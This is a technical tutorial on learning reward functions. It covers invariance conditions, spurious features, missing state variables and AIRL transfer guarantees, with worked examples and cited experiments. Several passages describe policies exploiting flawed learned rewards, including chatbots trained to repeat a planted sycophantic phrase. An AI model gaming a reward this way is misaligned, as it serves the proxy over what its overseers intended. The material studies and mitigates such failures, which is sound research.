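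This gives a check that needs no policy training. The tester runs the initial policy, sorts its failures by type, and compares the average score of each type with that of the behaviour it could displace. Luo and colleagues used the check on a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy, to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks after training. Training raised the rate from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The check can only find failures that the initial policy already produces. The Reacher arm's fast spinning was absent from the training data, so it might not have appeared until a policy was trained on the reward.

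The table lists common results of these tests, with a likely cause and a sensible next step for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High held-out accuracy, but 0.5 or lower with the correlation reversed | The model relies on the reversed feature | Add swapped pairs, or train the model to ignore the feature |
| The score moves when an irrelevant input changes | The model depends on that input, perhaps only moderately | Remove the input or penalise the dependence |
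| The gradient on a relevant feature keeps its sign where it should flip | The training data cover only one side | Add comparisons from the other side; removing distractors will not help |
| Results vary widely between training runs | The data fit several different rewards | Choose comparisons on which the runs disagree |
| The learned score rises in policy training while true return falls | The policy has left the states in the training data | Inspect its trajectories for inputs with unusual ranges |
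| The policy is poor, but the learned reward ranks a good policy above it | Policy training failed | Fix policy training before changing the reward |
| Success rises together with one kind of failure | That failure outscores the behaviour it replaces | Score each type of failure separately and add comparisons against successes |

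## Deciding what the reward should be invariant to

Several of these tests need a list of irrelevant features, and so does training a reward model to ignore them. The designer also has to decide what "ignore" means. Papers use "invariance" for at least five conditions, and a reward can meet one while violating another.

| Condition | What has to hold | What it takes to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy invariance | $r(s) = r(\tilde{s})$ for a state and its altered copy | Altered copies |
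| Group invariance | $r(s,a) = r(gs, ga)$ for every transformation $g$ in a group, such as a mirror image | A rule for transforming each part of the state and action |
| Counterfactual invariance | The score would have been the same if the irrelevant feature had been different | A causal account of what else would have changed |
| Independence | Scores have the same distribution at every value of the feature | A record of the feature for each training example |
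| Shared optimum | The same reward function is optimal in every training setting | Data from at least two settings |

A constant reward meets the first four conditions, so they are useful only together with a loss for ranking comparisons wrongly.

### Copies, mirror images and counterfactuals

Copy invariance is the easiest to train, but it requires copies that differ from the originals only in the feature the reward should ignore. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) asked a language model to rewrite responses, changing only one attribute, such as sentiment, but the rewrites nearly always corrected typos too. Training a reward model to score originals and rewrites equally would therefore also teach it to ignore typos.

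To measure how a reward model responds to an attribute such as sentiment, Reber and colleagues rewrite each response to change the attribute, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to clean text and 0 to text with typos, regardless of sentiment. If the first rewrite also fixes a typo in the original, the score rises from 0 to 1, which looks like an effect of sentiment. The second rewrite is also clean and scores 1, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. This works if side effects such as fixing typos do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute. Pairs of rewrites would probably also make better training copies than an original paired with its rewrite.

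Group invariance applies to transformations that can be combined and undone. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cart that balances a pole. The state contains the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity, and the action is a force on the cart. In the mirror image, all four change sign and the reward should stay the same. Flipping only the angle would turn a pole that is falling over into one swinging back upright. Other quantities, such as time or temperature, do not change in a mirror image.

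The pole's angle is relevant to the reward and only the difference between left and right is irrelevant, so deleting an input would not achieve this invariance. Zhen and colleagues also prove that if the environment's dynamics have the same symmetry as the reward, at least one optimal policy has it too. But if the cart's motor is weaker in one direction, the best policy may be asymmetric even though the reward is symmetric.

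Counterfactual invariance comes closest to the everyday meaning of ignoring a feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it for predictors in general. Let $s(z)$ be the state as it would have been if the irrelevant feature had taken the value $z$, with all else left fixed. The condition is then

$$r(s(z)) = r(s(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

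Counterfactual invariance can differ from copy invariance, because changing one feature may change others. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts from a product review's text whether readers will find it helpful. The designer wants the model to ignore sentiment, but an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review. Swapping "great" for "bad" in the finished text leaves that detail in place, but the reviewer would not have included it if they had been less enthusiastic. A counterfactually invariant model therefore cannot use detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail is useful wherever the model is deployed.

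Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that the irrelevant feature does not affect. If the feature affects everything, only constant functions remain, so it helps to define the feature narrowly. For example, the feature could be padding, meaning words that add nothing, rather than length. Changing the length of an answer can change almost everything about it, since a 50-word answer has no room for a long proof, but changing the amount of padding does not change the content.

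### A correct reward can fail the independence condition

No dataset shows what a given response would have been at a different length. Researchers therefore often penalise the statistical link between the score and a feature such as length, which they can compute from ordinary data. In a simple example, four responses answer the same question, the true reward is quality, and the extra words in the first response are padding.

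| Quality | Words | True reward | Quality − words/150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | −0.67 |

Adding or removing padding does not change a response's quality, so the true reward is counterfactually invariant to padding. But the only long response happens to be good, so the correlation between reward and length is 0.58. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) includes the squared correlation as a penalty in its training objective. Here, that penalty adds 0.33 to the loss of the correct reward.

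The reward in the last column has exactly zero correlation with length, so it incurs no penalty, and it ranks both good responses above both bad ones. But it subtracts 0.67 for every 100 words of padding, so a good response of 300 words would score −1, below a bad one of 100 words. The penalty has replaced a reward that ignores length with one that depends on it. How far training moves toward such a reward depends on the penalty's weight.

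Full independence is stricter than zero correlation. In this example, every long response is good, compared with a third of the short ones. A score that depends only on quality can therefore have the same distribution at both lengths only if good and bad responses score the same.

A reward can also be statistically independent of length even though it depends on length for every answer. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to long answers and 0 to short ones on half of all questions, and does the reverse on the other half. If both lengths are equally common on every question, half of the long answers and half of the short answers score 1. But changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, flips its score. Fawkes and Evans use a similar example to prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no output would change if the feature changed. The terminology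 obscures this difference between independence and invariance. For instance, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their condition "causal invariance" but write it as independence.

The shared-optimum condition behind invariant risk minimisation also differs from counterfactual invariance. If the larger cube is red in two factories, any weights on size and colour that sum to 4 are optimal in both, including weights that ignore size. Conversely, suppose colour varies freely but one factory's annotator is careful and the other's is careless. The best weights might be (4, 0) in the first factory and (2, 0) in the second, so neither reward is optimal in both even though both ignore colour.

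### Which independence condition follows from the data

A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy some independence condition, although independence does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues showed that the right condition depends on how the data were generated. They write $f(X)$ for the prediction, $Z$ for the irrelevant feature and $Y$ for the label.

- If the text causes the label, and $Z$ and $Y$ are linked through a common cause, then $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$. For example, readers vote on a review after reading it, and people who buy books may both write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more often.
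- If the label causes the text, then $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ among examples with the same $Y$. For example, a reviewer decides how many stars a film deserves and then writes the review.
- If the text causes the label but the link comes from how someone selected the data, the second condition applies again, provided that the link is purely spurious. This means that once $Z$ is known, the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect contains all the information about the label.

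The first condition is called marginal and the second conditional. To enforce either, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty compares predictions across values of $Z$, and the conditional penalty does so separately for each label.

In the length example, the conditional penalty would not penalise the true reward, which is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones at every length. It would penalise the reward in the last column, which scores the two good responses differently. The marginal condition fails here because its derivation assumes that the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ is statistically independent of $Z$. Veitch and colleagues give this assumption as their main limitation and warn that their method discards too much information when the two share a common cause. For example,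 a careful writer may produce answers that are both better and longer.

Conditioning on the label works in this example because the label is quality itself. If annotators sometimes chose a response for its length, the long responses among those they chose would be worse on average, and the correct reward would violate conditional invariance too.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews. They trained classifiers to predict either a review's helpfulness, where the text causes the label, or the product's category, where the label causes the text. Then they swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the classifier less sensitive to the swaps. The marginal penalty made the category classifier more sensitive.

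In the training data for the helpfulness task, sentiment agreed with the label (positive with "helpful", negative with "unhelpful") only 30% of the time. When this rose to 80% in the test data, the classifier without a penalty did worse than chance. With the matching penalty, accuracy held up much better, though it was slightly lower on data like the training data.

The right condition for a chatbot's reward model is harder to determine. Annotators usually read the responses before choosing, so the text causes the label. But some datasets come from asking for one good and one bad answer, in which case the label causes the text. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that one can often describe the same language task either way.

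In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) derived the marginal condition for reward models but tested both the marginal and conditional versions. In one dataset, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. A reward of 1 for preferred responses and 0 for rejected ones has a correlation of 0.6 with this phrase, so it violates the marginal condition, but it meets the conditional one. They then trained chatbots on the learned rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase on 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

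The order was different on film reviews in which every positive review touched on one topic. Accuracy averaged about 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the marginal penalty and 59% with the conditional one, although the conditional penalty reduced the topic's influence more. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so for now it makes sense to try both penalties and test the results on altered copies.

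### Where knowledge of irrelevance can come from

Correlations cannot show which features are irrelevant. Eisenstein demonstrates this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. Conversely, suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, as are "delicious" and "disappointing". None of these words predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing one reverses it. He concludes that any meaningful definition of a spurious feature requires knowledge of the task.

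The most direct way to find out which features are irrelevant is to have the designer list them. This assumes that the designer thinks of all of them and is right about each. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the true label often depends on features that researchers call spurious. For example, a classifier can rely too much on negation words, but one that ignored them would misread many sentences.

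Symmetry lets the designer declare many differences irrelevant at once. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) rotate and mirror demonstrations by teams of robots and add the results to the training data. They prove that this never raises an upper bound on the error of the recovered reward if the environment's dynamics and the expert's policy both have the symmetry. On a public road, the physics is nearly unchanged by mirroring, but the expert's policy is not symmetric, because a mirrored demonstration would show the car driving on the wrong side.

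In *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and Lan (2026) learn the transformations from data and allow them to be approximate. If a transformation preserves the dynamics exactly and changes the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of time, it changes the best achievable return by at most $\varepsilon/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the discount rate. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward mismatch of 0.01 per unit of time changes that return by at most 0.2. But the method searches for transformations that preserve a fitted reward model, so it cannot discover that colour is irrelevant if that model relies on colour.

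The person who wants the task done can also indicate which features matter. An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" suggests which parts of the state are relevant, and a language model can turn it into a mask. This assumes that anything the instruction leaves out is irrelevant, but people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Annotators can instead give a reason for each choice, as in the work by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues. This assumes that they know the reasons for their choices and mention everything that mattered.

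Finally, a designer can compare several demonstrators or environments and treat whatever varies between them as irrelevant, without having to name it. This fails if all the demonstrators share a habit, or if they differ because they want different things.

### Features that matter only in some contexts

All of this becomes harder when a feature is relevant in some states and irrelevant in others. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should keep its distance from a hot stove but can pass freely over a cold one. A simple reward for this is

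$$r(s) = -w \cdot \text{heat} \cdot \text{closeness},$$

where heat is 0 when the stove is off. Training this reward to ignore closeness everywhere would set $w$ to zero, and the robot would then pass over a hot stove. The right condition is $r(s) = r(\tilde{s})$ when the stove is off and $\tilde{s}$ differs from $s$ only in closeness.

*The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* calls a feature primary if it is informative alone, and contextual if it is informative only in combination with others. Eisenstein's balanced "was" and "wasn't" are contextual, so a designer who checked features one at a time would wrongly discard them.

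Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the effect of context separately from the person's priorities. They show someone two states and ask in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the states are equal, which is the right answer whenever the stove is off in both. The system uses these answers to learn a "calibrated" version of the feature that accounts for context. It then uses ordinary comparisons to determine how much weight each calibrated feature gets.

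In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, this approach needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons to match the accuracy of methods that learned context implicitly. With 5 to 10 comparisons, its accuracy was up to 15% better. Every method had first learned from the same number of other questions, either 100 or 300 depending on the experiment. However, the calibrated features sometimes varied when they should have been constant, such as when the stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing states at random, which left out important cases. Asking more questions about states with the stove off should help.

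They also tested the questions on 12 people. Seven had roughly the same preference about distance from the stove, and the other five each had a different one. A list of irrelevant features that suits one user may therefore be wrong for another.

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies features whose relevance depends on context, in classification and imitation learning. A self-driving car should usually ignore a neighbouring car's braking, because that car may just be turning. But at a pedestrian crossing, the braking may be the only sign that someone is stepping into the road. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a predictor that must work the same way in every context drops such a feature everywhere and loses accuracy where it would have helped.

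In their method, people mark the relevant features on a small part of the data, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. A second model learns the task from data in which noise or zeros replace the features predicted to be irrelevant. They tested it on a task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill. In some states, noise obscured the car's velocity, and its previous action was useful only in those states. A policy that never saw the previous action had an average return of −170, and one that always saw it had −194. With marks on 10% of the data, their method reached −140.

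For a language model, the question provides the context. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, because the qualities that made one answer better, such as a correct date, no longer matter. The Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is smallest when both scores are equal, so training on these examples encourages copy invariance in that context only.

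### What to write down before training

Before choosing a training method, the designer should write down the following.

- Which change is irrelevant, and what stays fixed. "Padding may change while the content stays the same" is usable, but "length may change" is too broad.
- What has to change together with the feature. In a mirror image, the action changes as well as the state.
- In which states the feature is irrelevant, and for which users.
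- Where this knowledge comes from, and what evidence would show that it is wrong.
- How the labels arose, if training will use an independence penalty. This includes whether the feature and true quality share a common cause.
- How strictly to enforce the invariance. When Veitch and colleagues made their penalty too strong on one dataset, the classifier gave the same answer to every input.
- Which changes must still affect the score. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. For the cubes, swapping the colours should leave the ranking alone and swapping the sizes should reverse it. A constant reward would pass the first test and fail the second.

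## Choosing what the reward model sees: adding missing variables and removing superfluous ones

An invariance constraint makes a reward model ignore certain differences between states, but it cannot make the model respond to a difference that the state does not record. If a good situation and a bad one have the same state, every function of the state gives them the same score, and a constraint only narrows the choice among those functions. The designer therefore has to decide what goes into the state before deciding what the reward should ignore.

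### A door that needs a key

Suppose a door pays a reward of 1 if the agent holds a key when it arrives, and 0 otherwise. The reward model's state records only the agent's location. Each visit to the door in the training data comes with the reward it earned, and the agent held the key on a share $p$ of these visits. A least-squares fit gives the door the score $r$ that minimises

$$p\,(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2,$$

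and the minimum is at $r = p$. If the agent had the key on 80% of visits in one dataset and 30% in another, the door is worth 0.8 according to the first and 0.3 according to the second, although the task is the same. More data would only measure these shares more precisely. The average squared error would stay at $p(1-p)$, or 0.16 and 0.21.

Both rewards lead to the same bad policy. They give the same score for reaching the door with or without the key, so fetching the key only delays the reward. The agent therefore walks straight to the door without the key and earns no true reward.

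Adding one bit to the state solves the problem. The bit is 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 if not. The fitted score at the door is then 1 with the key and 0 without it, on any dataset that includes both kinds of visit.

If the state has other inputs but still doesn't record whether the agent has the key, the model will use any input that predicts this. Suppose the key hangs to the left of the door, so 80% of visits in the first dataset come from the left. The agent has the key on 95% of those visits and on 20% of visits from the right. A model that sees the direction of approach scores the door at 0.95 from the left and 0.2 from the right. Direction is irrelevant, so a designer might train the model to ignore it. The score then returns to 0.8 from both sides, and the agent still has no reason to fetch the key.

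### Hiding the food from a feeding robot

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of missing variables in their Feeding task, where the true reward depends partly on how much food ends up in the patient's mouth and how much on the floor. A policy trained on a reward model that received all the relevant variables succeeded in 97.3% of trials. (The success rate in their main experiment was only 60.3%, probably because the reward model there was a smaller network.) When information about the food was left out of the reward model's input, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

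The robot did not need to see the food to do the task, since a policy with the same partial view succeeded in 99.0% of trials when it was trained on the true reward. The reward model may therefore still need a variable even if a good policy can do without it.

As in the key example, the model made up for the missing variable by putting more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is relevant, and also on one joint angle and two components of the action.

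Unlike the effect of label noise, this failure was visible on the training data, where the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for the model that received all the variables. By the EPIC formula, these distances correspond to correlations of 0.06 and 0.95. Policy training then led much further from the training states, with a KL divergence of 45.7 instead of 4.7.

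### When the information is there but the feature is not

In Itch Scratching, the reward model had all the information it needed. To scratch successfully, the tool must touch the target far enough from the previous contact, without pressing too hard. The inputs included the tool's current and previous positions and forces. Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors, but the resulting policies still failed to scratch.

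Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input called "scratched", which records whether the robot has just made a successful scratching motion. The KL divergence between the policy's states and the training states also fell, from 15.6 to 8.6. The researchers suspect that the model had learned simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, instead of a rule that combines many variables, each of which matters only in some contexts.

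This result shows how much a good feature can help, but not how to get one. The true reward includes a term for successful scratches, so the new input gave the model a large part of what it had to learn. When a task's true reward is unknown, someone has to write such a feature by hand or teach it.

### Teaching a feature with traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let people teach a robot one feature at a time. Asking for numerical values would take many labels, and people are unreliable at giving them. The person instead moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with the robot's arm above the laptop and guide it away. This produces a feature trace, a sequence of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ along which the feature $\phi$ never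 increases:

$$\phi(s_i) \ge \phi(s_j) \quad \text{whenever } i < j.$$

Every pair of states in a trace is a comparison, so a trace of 100 states contains 4,950 comparisons. A neural network learns $\phi$ from these, and the robot then learns how much weight to give the feature from ordinary demonstrations or corrections. The person can teach all the features in advance, or the robot can start with a few known features and ask for traces when it detects that these cannot account for the person's corrections.

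In experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm, the learned features were close to the true ones. When one feature was missing from a known set, teaching the robot that feature gave a reward that generalised better than one learned directly from the raw state. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method usually still did better, but the results were less clear for features taught by novices, who used a simulator.

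A taught feature can itself pick up spurious correlations. If every trace lifted the arm straight up from the laptop, height would fit the traces as well as horizontal distance. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend varied traces, here ones that start at different heights and move outwards in all directions. They expect varied traces to be harder to provide for features such as slowing down near objects.

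Traces can supply only features that are functions of inputs the robot already has, such as "scratched". Whether the agent is holding the key can't be computed from its current location, so traces can't supply that information.

### Learning a memory from trajectory labels

If the agent can pick up the key only by visiting a certain place, its past locations show whether it has the key. The reward is then non-Markovian, which means that it depends on the history as well as on the current state and action. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn a reward together with the memory it needs. They write the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ as

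$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is the memory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it. For the key, $h$ starts at 0 and $\delta$ sets it to 1 permanently when the agent reaches the key's location. In general nobody specifies $h$ or $\delta$. A recurrent neural network learns both, along with $R$, by minimising the squared error between predicted and labelled totals. The labels cover whole trajectories, so the network has to work out which steps earned the reward.

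One of their five simulated tasks is almost the same as the door example. The agent sees only its position, and a treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has visited a key zone. The mean squared error in predicted totals was 7.76 for a model without memory and 0.39 for their preferred model with memory. In nearly all the tests, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the preferred model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

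Early and colleagues also gave the learned memory to the policy. This mattered because policies performed poorly when they were given only the visible state, even when trained on the true reward. An agent in a corridor between the key and the door has to walk toward the key if it doesn't have it and toward the door if it does, so its policy needs that information. The feeding robot, by contrast, could move the spoon carefully whether or not it observed the food.

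These experiments used numerical labels computed from a known reward. People would find such labels harder to give than comparisons, and their labels would contain other kinds of error. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough to store the relevant history and limited the memory to that size.

Even this small memory stored something irrelevant. In the key task, the memory separated states with the key from states without it, but it also separated states by horizontal position, which reflected where the agent had started. This did no harm here, but it could have become a distractor in a dataset where most successful agents started on the left.

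A reward machine is a human-readable memory consisting of a few named states, such as "no key" and "has key", with events that move the agent between them and a reward rule for each. The designer can check that it stores nothing else. However, as Early and colleagues note, methods that learn such structures from data often rely on task-specific propositions, so someone first has to provide a detector for events such as "picked up the key".

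### Removing variables by their correlation with good behaviour

The opposite problem is a state with too many variables. Removing distractors helped greatly in Reacher, but Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could tell which inputs were irrelevant. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) select features without that knowledge in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, has four state variables and therefore 14 candidates.

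The selection relies on the maximum-entropy formula, under which the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. The researchers estimate each demonstrated trajectory's probability from how often its states appear in the demonstrations. They then test how well each feature alone predicts this probability and keep the best ones.

In CartPole, a policy trained with the selected features balanced the pole for an average of 455 steps out of a maximum of 500. The average was 115 steps with all the candidate features and 93 with features the researchers had picked by hand. On two other tasks, policies trained with the selected features and with the full set performed about equally well.

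The method discards noise well, but it can keep a spurious feature. In the taxi example, the number of billboards on a route could help predict how common the route is. The method can also discard contextual features, because it tests each feature separately. The experiments could not reveal either fault, because they tested each policy in the environment that the demonstrations came from.

### Removing actions so that the reward survives new dynamics

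A designer may also want to remove the action from the reward model's input. This is useful when the reward has to work in an environment with different dynamics, where the same actions have different effects.

Adding a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains one. The term is harmless if the model computes it from the actual next state $s'$. But a reward model that receives only the state and action has to predict $s'$, and that prediction can be wrong in a new environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) identifies this as a reason why learned rewards fail to transfer.

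For example, an agent at a junction can press "left", which takes it to room L, or "right", which takes it to room R. Room L gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the episode ends in either room. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward still to come, is 1 in room L, 0 in room R and 0.9 at the junction. Using these values as $\Phi$ gives the following rewards.

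| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press "left" at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Press "right" at the junction | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Room L | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Room R | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards make "left" the best choice. If someone swaps the wires so that "left" leads to room R, the best choice under the true reward becomes "right". But the shaped reward encodes the expert's action rather than the expert's goal. It still penalises "right" by 0.9 and gives no reward in either room, so the agent presses "left" and ends up in the wrong room.

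Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), separates the two. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a transition came from the expert or from the current policy $\pi$:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$, and so becomes harder to distinguish from the expert. When neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve, $f$ equals the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse that action is than the expert's average behaviour in that state. The function $h$ can account for the shaping part of $f$, which leaves $g$ as an estimate of the true reward. The designer then keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Because $g$ takes only the state as input, it cannot reward the action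 of pressing "left" itself.

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward without the extra function $h$. It compares how often the expert and the current policy visit each state, adjusts the reward to favour trajectories through states that the expert visits more often, and then retrains the policy.

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after they changed the transition probabilities. When the learned reward depended on both states and actions, the policy was only slightly better than random. They then learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards and used it to train an ant with two disabled legs, which has to move quite differently. Ni and colleagues later repeated this test. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse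 Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) also repeated it, using a method called ML-IRL.

| State-only reward learned with | Return of the disabled ant | Return with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | 315.5 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 145.5 | 315.5 |
| ML-IRL | 187.7 | 320.2 |

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, copying the expert's policy directly gave a return of −58.8, so all four rewards transferred something useful. But even the best achieved only 59% of what the true reward did. When Ni and colleagues restricted plain maximum entropy IRL to states, it did as well as f-IRL, which suggests that the restriction matters more than the method.

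Removing actions hurts when the true reward depends on them. The true rewards in Reacher and Feeding, for instance, penalise large actions, and no state-only reward can represent that penalty exactly. When Fu and colleagues tested AIRL without changing the environment, dropping actions lowered its return from 1,840 to 892 in HalfCheetah and from 1,239 to 1,089 for the ant. Zeng and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect. Including actions helped on three of their five tasks, but the state-only reward did better on the other two, one of which was HalfCheetah.

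### When a state-only reward is guaranteed to transfer

Fu and colleagues support the restriction with a theorem that the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, and therefore works under all dynamics, if the following conditions hold.

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward leads to the same optimal policy as the true one in the training environment, where optimal policies also get a bonus for randomness.
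- The training environment is "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. All states must be linked.

The proof starts from the fact that the two rewards can differ only by a shaping term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$, for some function $f$ of the state. Both rewards ignore the action, so this term must be the same for every action. If each action leads to a single next state, $f$ must be equal at all states that can follow $s$. The links extend this equality to all states, so $f$ is constant, and so is the shaping term.

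The argument fails when outcomes are random, because then only the average of $f$ has to be the same for every action. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, and each sends it to one of three states with equal probability. All the states are linked, so the environment is decomposable. But the buttons do the same thing, so the expert has no reason to prefer either, whatever the states' rewards. Every state-only reward therefore fits the expert's behaviour, and the demonstrations provide no information about the true one.

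Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found a random environment that is decomposable but does not force $f$ to be constant. They propose a different condition. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The condition is then

$$\text{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

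This condition does not repair the theorem, because the two-button environment also satisfies it. There, every entry of $\mathbf{P}$ is 1/3 and the rank is 2, as required. The matrix averages over the expert's actions, so it cannot show whether different actions have different effects, and an expert's choices are informative because of those differences.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They model $\mathbf{P}$ as a random matrix in which all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. They conclude that when AIRL's rewards transfer badly, the algorithm that trains the policy is to blame. The two-button example undermines this conclusion because meeting the rank condition does not guarantee transfer.

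Policy training may still explain some of the failures. Ni et al. and Zeng et al. both report that AIRL performed poorly on standard tasks even after extensive tuning. Both papers by Zhang's group recommend learning the reward with the PPO algorithm and then training the new policy with SAC. One of their reasons is that SAC also rewards randomness in the policy. If the expert did not value randomness, a reward learned with SAC has to compensate with a term that depends on the training environment.

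Earlier transfer guarantees assumed that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that these guarantees can fail when the learner has only demonstrations. The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how much two environments' dynamics differ. Demonstrations from two experts in sufficiently different environments can give a reward that transfers to any dynamics, while one expert is enough only for small changes in dynamics.

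Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, computed from the actual next state, also preserves the best policy under all dynamics. The converse does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action, which is the case that matters for deciding whether to remove the action.

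None of these results protects against distractors within the state. A state-only reward can still depend on a cube's colour if colour and size always go together in training. Enlarging the state can even let the reward depend on the action again. If the state at the junction includes a memory of the last button pressed, a state-only reward can give 1 for "last pressed left". This reward fits the original environment perfectly but fails when someone swaps the wires. The theorem does not rule this out, because "in room R after pressing left" is a state that never occurred in training.

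### Deciding what to include

Each added variable may supply a missing cause or become a new distractor. Accidental correlations are the easier risk to control, because more data makes them less likely. Suppose the training data contain 10 visits to the door, and the designer adds 1,000 irrelevant bits that are each 0 or 1 at random. One such bit matches all 10 rewards with probability $1/2^{10}$, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 62%. With 20 visits, that chance falls to 0.1%. But if a bit always accompanies the key because of how someone collected the data, collecting more visits the same way will not distinguish the bit's effect from the key's.

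The following steps keep both risks in view.

1. Ask the people whose judgement the reward should capture what they look at, including past events. For each item, look for two situations that differ in it but have the same state. If people would score them differently, the state lacks something.
2. Search the training data for cases that look nearly identical to the model but have different labels, and ask the annotators to judge them again. If they change their minds at random, the cause is probably noise. If they give the same answers again, a variable is probably missing.
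3. Make the smallest addition that supplies it. If a sensor or a one-bit record of an event will do, use that. If the inputs contain the information but the model fails to combine them, write the feature by hand or teach it with traces. Learn a memory only if the history matters and nobody can specify what to record.
4. Give the policy the new variable too, unless there is good reason to think that it can act well without it.
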